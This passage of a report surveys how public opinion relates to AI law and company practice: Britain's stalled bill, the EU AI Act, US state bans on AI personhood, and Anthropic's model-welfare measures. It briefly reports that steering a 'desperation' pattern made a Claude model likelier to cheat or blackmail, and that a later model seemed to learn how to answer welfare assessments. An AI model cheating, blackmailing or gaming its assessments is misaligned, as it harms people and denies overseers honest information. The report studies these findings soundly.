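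Most of these officials (57%) also thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and 52% felt too poorly informed to make any. They were probably thinking of decisions about software, but three years later data centres that needed planning permission had made AI an issue for township boards.

### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, popular support for regulating AI has not produced a law, even though the government has the votes to pass one. In the late 2024 survey of British adults, 72% said regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Labour had won a large majority that July after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Ministers kept postponing the legislation, and Britain still has no AI bill.

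Veto points can't explain the bill's delay, though they might in Washington. Newspapers reported in 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to stay in step with the Trump administration, and the government also wanted to attract investment from AI companies. It had to weigh those aims against the views of a public that liked the idea of regulation but rarely mentioned it. The poll question was also mild, since someone can feel that laws would be reassuring without caring whether Parliament passes one this year.

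The European Union, by contrast, legislated without much public pressure. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release, when AI was far from the top of Europeans' concerns. The European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Hatz and colleagues call it the world's most comprehensive legislation on AI.

Public opinion can't explain why only the EU passed such a broad AI law. In a 2017 Eurobarometer survey, 88% of people agreed that robots and AI needed careful management, but similar majorities exist in Britain and the United States. The way the EU works explains more. Only the Commission can formally propose EU laws, its president had promised one on AI before taking office in 2019, and a single set of rules suited companies that would otherwise face 27. The arrival of ChatGPT during the negotiations then led legislators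 to add rules for general-purpose models.

A law that the public never demanded is also easier to weaken. In November 2025, after complaints from industry and several governments, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Campaign groups objected, but few voters are likely to have noticed.

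## Have views on machine sentience reached law or company practice?

By September 2026, lawmakers in 12 US states had introduced bills to stop AI from becoming a legal person, and four states had enacted them, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Most Americans would probably approve of these bills, since only 31% of AIMS respondents with an opinion supported legal rights for sentient AIs in 2026. But the sponsors hardly mentioned public opinion when giving their reasons, which included dairy farming and the image of God.

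Denying AI legal personhood leaves open whether the law could protect a machine that felt pain. Dogs aren't legal persons, but every US state punishes cruelty to them.

### Rivers, cows and robots

Idaho passed the first of these laws in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Liebman (2026) recounts the hearings in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, told senators that the agriculture industry had raised the subject with her because it feared personhood for animals. She knew of no campaign for animal personhood in Idaho but called her bill "proactive". As an example involving AI, she said that a planned brothel in Texas was about to give its robots workers' rights.

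In Utah, Walt Brooks said that a constituent had suggested his bill and that he "honestly just laughed" at first. He then decided that environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon, and mentioned a river in Brazil, an elephant in New York and the treatment of dairy cows. In Liebman's account of the hearings, the only poll cited came from an opponent, who told the committee that 60% of Utahns supported a rights-of-nature approach to protecting the Great Salt Lake. The committee still approved the bill by a large majority.

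A bill in Washington state conflicted more directly with a public vote. In November 2024, Everett voters passed a ballot initiative giving the Snohomish River legal rights. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that a state representative responded three months later with a bill denying legal status to 11 categories of non-human entities, including AI, the weather and objects in space. The same categories appear in Utah's law and in bills from South Carolina and Missouri.

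| State | What the measure says about AI | Votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | It "shall not be granted personhood" | House 50–17, Senate 30–5 | Law, March 2022 |
| North Dakota | The word "person" does not include it | House 85–5 | Law, April 2023 |
| Utah | No government body may grant or recognise its personhood | House 58–11, Senate 19–6 | Law, March 2024 |
| Tennessee | The word "person" does not include it, or any machine | House 93–2, Senate 26–6 | Law, April 2026 |
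| Oklahoma | It cannot be a legal person | House 94–2 | Passed the House, March 2026 |
| Missouri | It cannot be a person, a spouse, an owner or a company officer | Not listed | Passed the Senate, May 2026, then failed in the House |
| Ohio | It is "nonsentient" and cannot be a person | None by April 2026 | In a House committee, April 2026 |

The North Dakota vote comes from Plural Policy's *HB 1361* (2023) and the Tennessee votes from the bill tracker FastDemocracy. An animal-rights group challenged Utah's law in January 2025, but a court dismissed the case that May without ruling on its merits.

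Across Idaho and Utah, Republicans voted for the bills by 162 to 5 and Democrats voted against them by 34 to 3. The public is much less divided over AI. *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence* found that liberals were more willing than conservatives to call sentient AI a person, but found no clear difference over whether it should be able to sue. The parties in Idaho and Utah were probably voting mostly on rivers and animals. Tennessee's law covers only machines, and Republicans hold 75 of the 99 seats in the state's House, so at least 18 Democrats must have voted for it. (The Senate vote looks more partisan, because Democrats hold exactly six seats there.)

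The sponsors of Tennessee's bill, Michele Reneau and Mark Pody, mentioned robot chief executives, chatbots running for office, and suicides among people who had become attached to a chatbot. Pody distinguishes AI from "God-created life" in Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). In *Machines Are Tools. People Are Persons*, on her campaign website, Reneau argues that if the law doesn't address the question, courts will decide it instead of elected representatives.

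Courts seem unlikely to recognize AI systems as legal persons soon. In an earlier survey of more than 500 American law professors, only about 6% thought that any artificially intelligent beings counted as persons under the law. The statutes denying AI personhood therefore change little for now, and mainly prevent a future judge from granting it.

### Declaring that machines can't feel

The four laws don't mention feelings, but some newer bills do. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. Its definition of AI includes "artificial superintelligence", so it would cover machines that don't exist yet. Claggett supports the bill because he believes that only humans are made in God's image, and AI Frontiers quotes him as saying that AI will "forever and always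 be non-sentient".

In polls, far fewer people support this claim than support denying AI rights. Most of the public agrees with the Ohio bill on personhood, but only a quarter of Americans in the 2024 AIMS survey thought AI could never be sentient.

Claggett also wants to outlaw the defence "it wasn't me, the AI did it", according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). The bill would make owners and users responsible for harm their systems cause, and calling a system "aligned" would not by itself excuse them. A legislature can do this without taking a position on sentience. California has already barred defendants from arguing that an AI acted autonomously, as Kalantry (2025) notes in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*.

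In Missouri, Senator Joe Nicola did cite a number, telling Missourinet that close to half of Americans had had "some type of intimate relation with an AI machine" (*Missouri bill says AI can't be a spouse, a CEO*, 2026). The number describes what people do rather than what they want from the law. It is also hard to believe, because Pew found that month that only 49% of adults used chatbots at all.

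Nicola's bill stalled in April because senators feared losing nearly $900 million in federal broadband money, according to the St. Joseph Post (2026). Trump's executive order had put such money at risk. The Senate passed the bill in May, but the House killed it after objections from industry. Most Missourians probably agreed that AI shouldn't be a legal person, but organised opposition and the threat to rural internet funding outweighed public opinion.

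### The ban that polls favour

In the 2026 AIMS survey, 69% of those with an opinion supported a global ban on developing sentient AI. The four state laws and the Ohio bill contain no such ban. The ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar proposed would not cover sentient AI that is not superintelligent.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has gone further than these legislators. In 2021 he called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so.

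A law like that would be hard to enforce, because inspectors would need a test for sentience. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, argues that none of the available tests can settle whether an AI is conscious. If the Ohio bill passed, state law would declare that no AI is sentient, and a state ban on sentient AI would have nothing to apply to until legislators changed that declaration.

### Europe's electronic persons

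In February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123 for a resolution on robotics. It suggested that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might eventually have the status of "electronic persons". This status was meant to ensure that somebody paid when a robot that learned from experience caused damage its makers couldn't have foreseen, not to protect robots from suffering.

More than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics objected in an open letter in 2018, partly because they thought the new status would let manufacturers escape responsibility. The European Commission, which would have had to propose any such law, left the idea out of its AI strategy that year, and the idea went no further. By 2020 the Parliament itself wanted new liability rules to make clear that AI systems had no legal personality.

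The European Parliament considered making AI a legal person so that someone would be answerable for harm, and Claggett wants to prevent AI personhood for much the same reason. The main objection to personhood, Kalantry explains, is that someone injured by an AI might be able to sue only the AI, which may own nothing, and not its developer. The legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that advanced systems should be able to own property and make contracts, because having something to lose could give them a reason to obey the law. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a "non-human corporation" that AI agents would run.

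None of these arguments depends on whether the machine feels anything. Companies are legal persons, though nobody thinks they feel pain. So a vote on AI personhood in the European Parliament or the Tennessee legislature is weak evidence of what legislators think about sentience.

### What companies have done

Anthropic has taken the best-known steps on the possible welfare of AI systems. In April 2025 it announced a research programme on "model welfare", to study whether its models have interests that matter morally. The announcement cited a report by researchers including Chalmers and Kyle Fish, who was by then working on the subject at Anthropic.

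That August Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end a conversation with a persistently abusive user, as a last resort. It said the models had shown apparent distress in tests. Users could start a new conversation straight away, so the measure hardly inconvenienced them. In November the company promised to preserve its publicly released models for as long as it exists, and to interview each one before retiring it.

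According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, Anthropic published welfare assessments alongside new models in the first half of 2026. For Claude Mythos, it brought in a clinical psychiatrist and Eleos AI, an organisation that studies AI welfare. Anthropic judged Mythos the "most psychologically settled" model it had trained. A later model, Opus 4.8, more readily produced requests for a say in its own training.

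Such answers are hard to evaluate because a company that trains a model also shapes what the model says about itself. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Opus 4.8 seems to have learned how to respond to welfare assessments. He also points to measurements of two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in which internal signals linked to happiness rose once the model identified the welfare team as the questioner.

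Anthropic also has a safety reason for this work. Its researchers found 171 patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that affect its behaviour somewhat as emotions affect human behaviour. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to cheat or use blackmail, while strengthening the one for calm made it less likely. It could therefore make sense for the company to treat its models as if they had feelings, even if it were sure they had none.

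There is little sign that the public asked for any of this. When the research group Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans about 16 possible concerns over AI, AI suffering came last by a wide margin. The sample was small, but the result fits the company's statement that it acted on expert opinion and its own tests.

Some critics suspect that companies stress their uncertainty about AI consciousness to deflect oversight, according to The Regulatory Review. The philosopher William MacAskill sees the opposite incentive, for companies to train models to deny being conscious. Both motives are plausible, and neither requires pressure from customers.

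### Responsibility and precaution

Pope Leo XIV wrote in his encyclical of May 2026 that AI systems do not have experiences or feel joy or pain. On 30 October he told AI scientists that giving AI rights or legal personhood risked obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. People can accept that warning without sharing his view of consciousness, since a company might blame its software whether or not the software feels anything.

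Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants developers to "engineer the illusion of consciousness out" of their products so that chatbots can't exploit people's empathy. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, two prominent advocates of AI safety, warn that AI personhood would make it impossible to shut systems down.

Advocates of AI welfare mostly argue from uncertainty. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, accepts that today's systems are probably not conscious, but says that refusing moral consideration to a machine that could feel would risk repeating the moral failures of factory farming. Neglecting machines that do feel could cause suffering on an enormous scale, because companies can copy software so easily, whereas protecting machines that feel nothing would waste some effort.

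This argument is stronger for some protections than for others. Bengio and Tegmark's warning implies that protecting an unfeeling machine could be disastrous too, if the machine were dangerous and had a right to stay switched on. But a rule against deliberately tormenting a machine would still let people turn it off. The public makes a similar distinction, with more support for welfare standards than for legal rights.

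Lucius Caviola and Austin Smith interviewed 29 specialists on machine sentience, many of whom thought laws were premature while the science was unsettled. Most preferred building institutions quietly to campaigning in public. All 27 who were asked about the state bans on AI personhood had concerns about them, including that a ban might wrongly settle whether AI is conscious.

The Regulatory Review suggests that such bans should expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. A later legislature can repeal the existing laws by an ordinary vote, so the Review goes too far in saying that they close the question "permanently". But somebody would have to care enough to try to repeal them, and legislatures leave most old laws alone.

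### Following the public or acting without it?

The state laws could be a response to public opposition to AI rights. They go in the direction most people favour, and legislators introduced many more such bills from 2025 onwards, while sympathy for sentient AIs was falling in the AIMS surveys. Votes of 93 to 2 and 94 to 2 also suggest that legislators expected few complaints.

The origins of the laws are better explained by a few people acting on a question most voters had never considered. Idaho's law began with farmers' worries about animals, Utah's with one constituent, and several later bills with Utah's text. Most of the known steps in the other direction came from a small group of researchers and one company. If falling sympathy had driven the bills, sponsors would probably have mentioned it, but their published statements are about accidents, marriage, God and the courts.

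Public opinion probably still made these measures easier to adopt. A legislator can safely deny machines rights that few voters want them to have, and Anthropic can let Claude leave an abusive conversation because other users lose nothing. No legislature or company has yet tested how people would react to a protection that cost them something, such as an AI welfare law that doubled the price of a chatbot.
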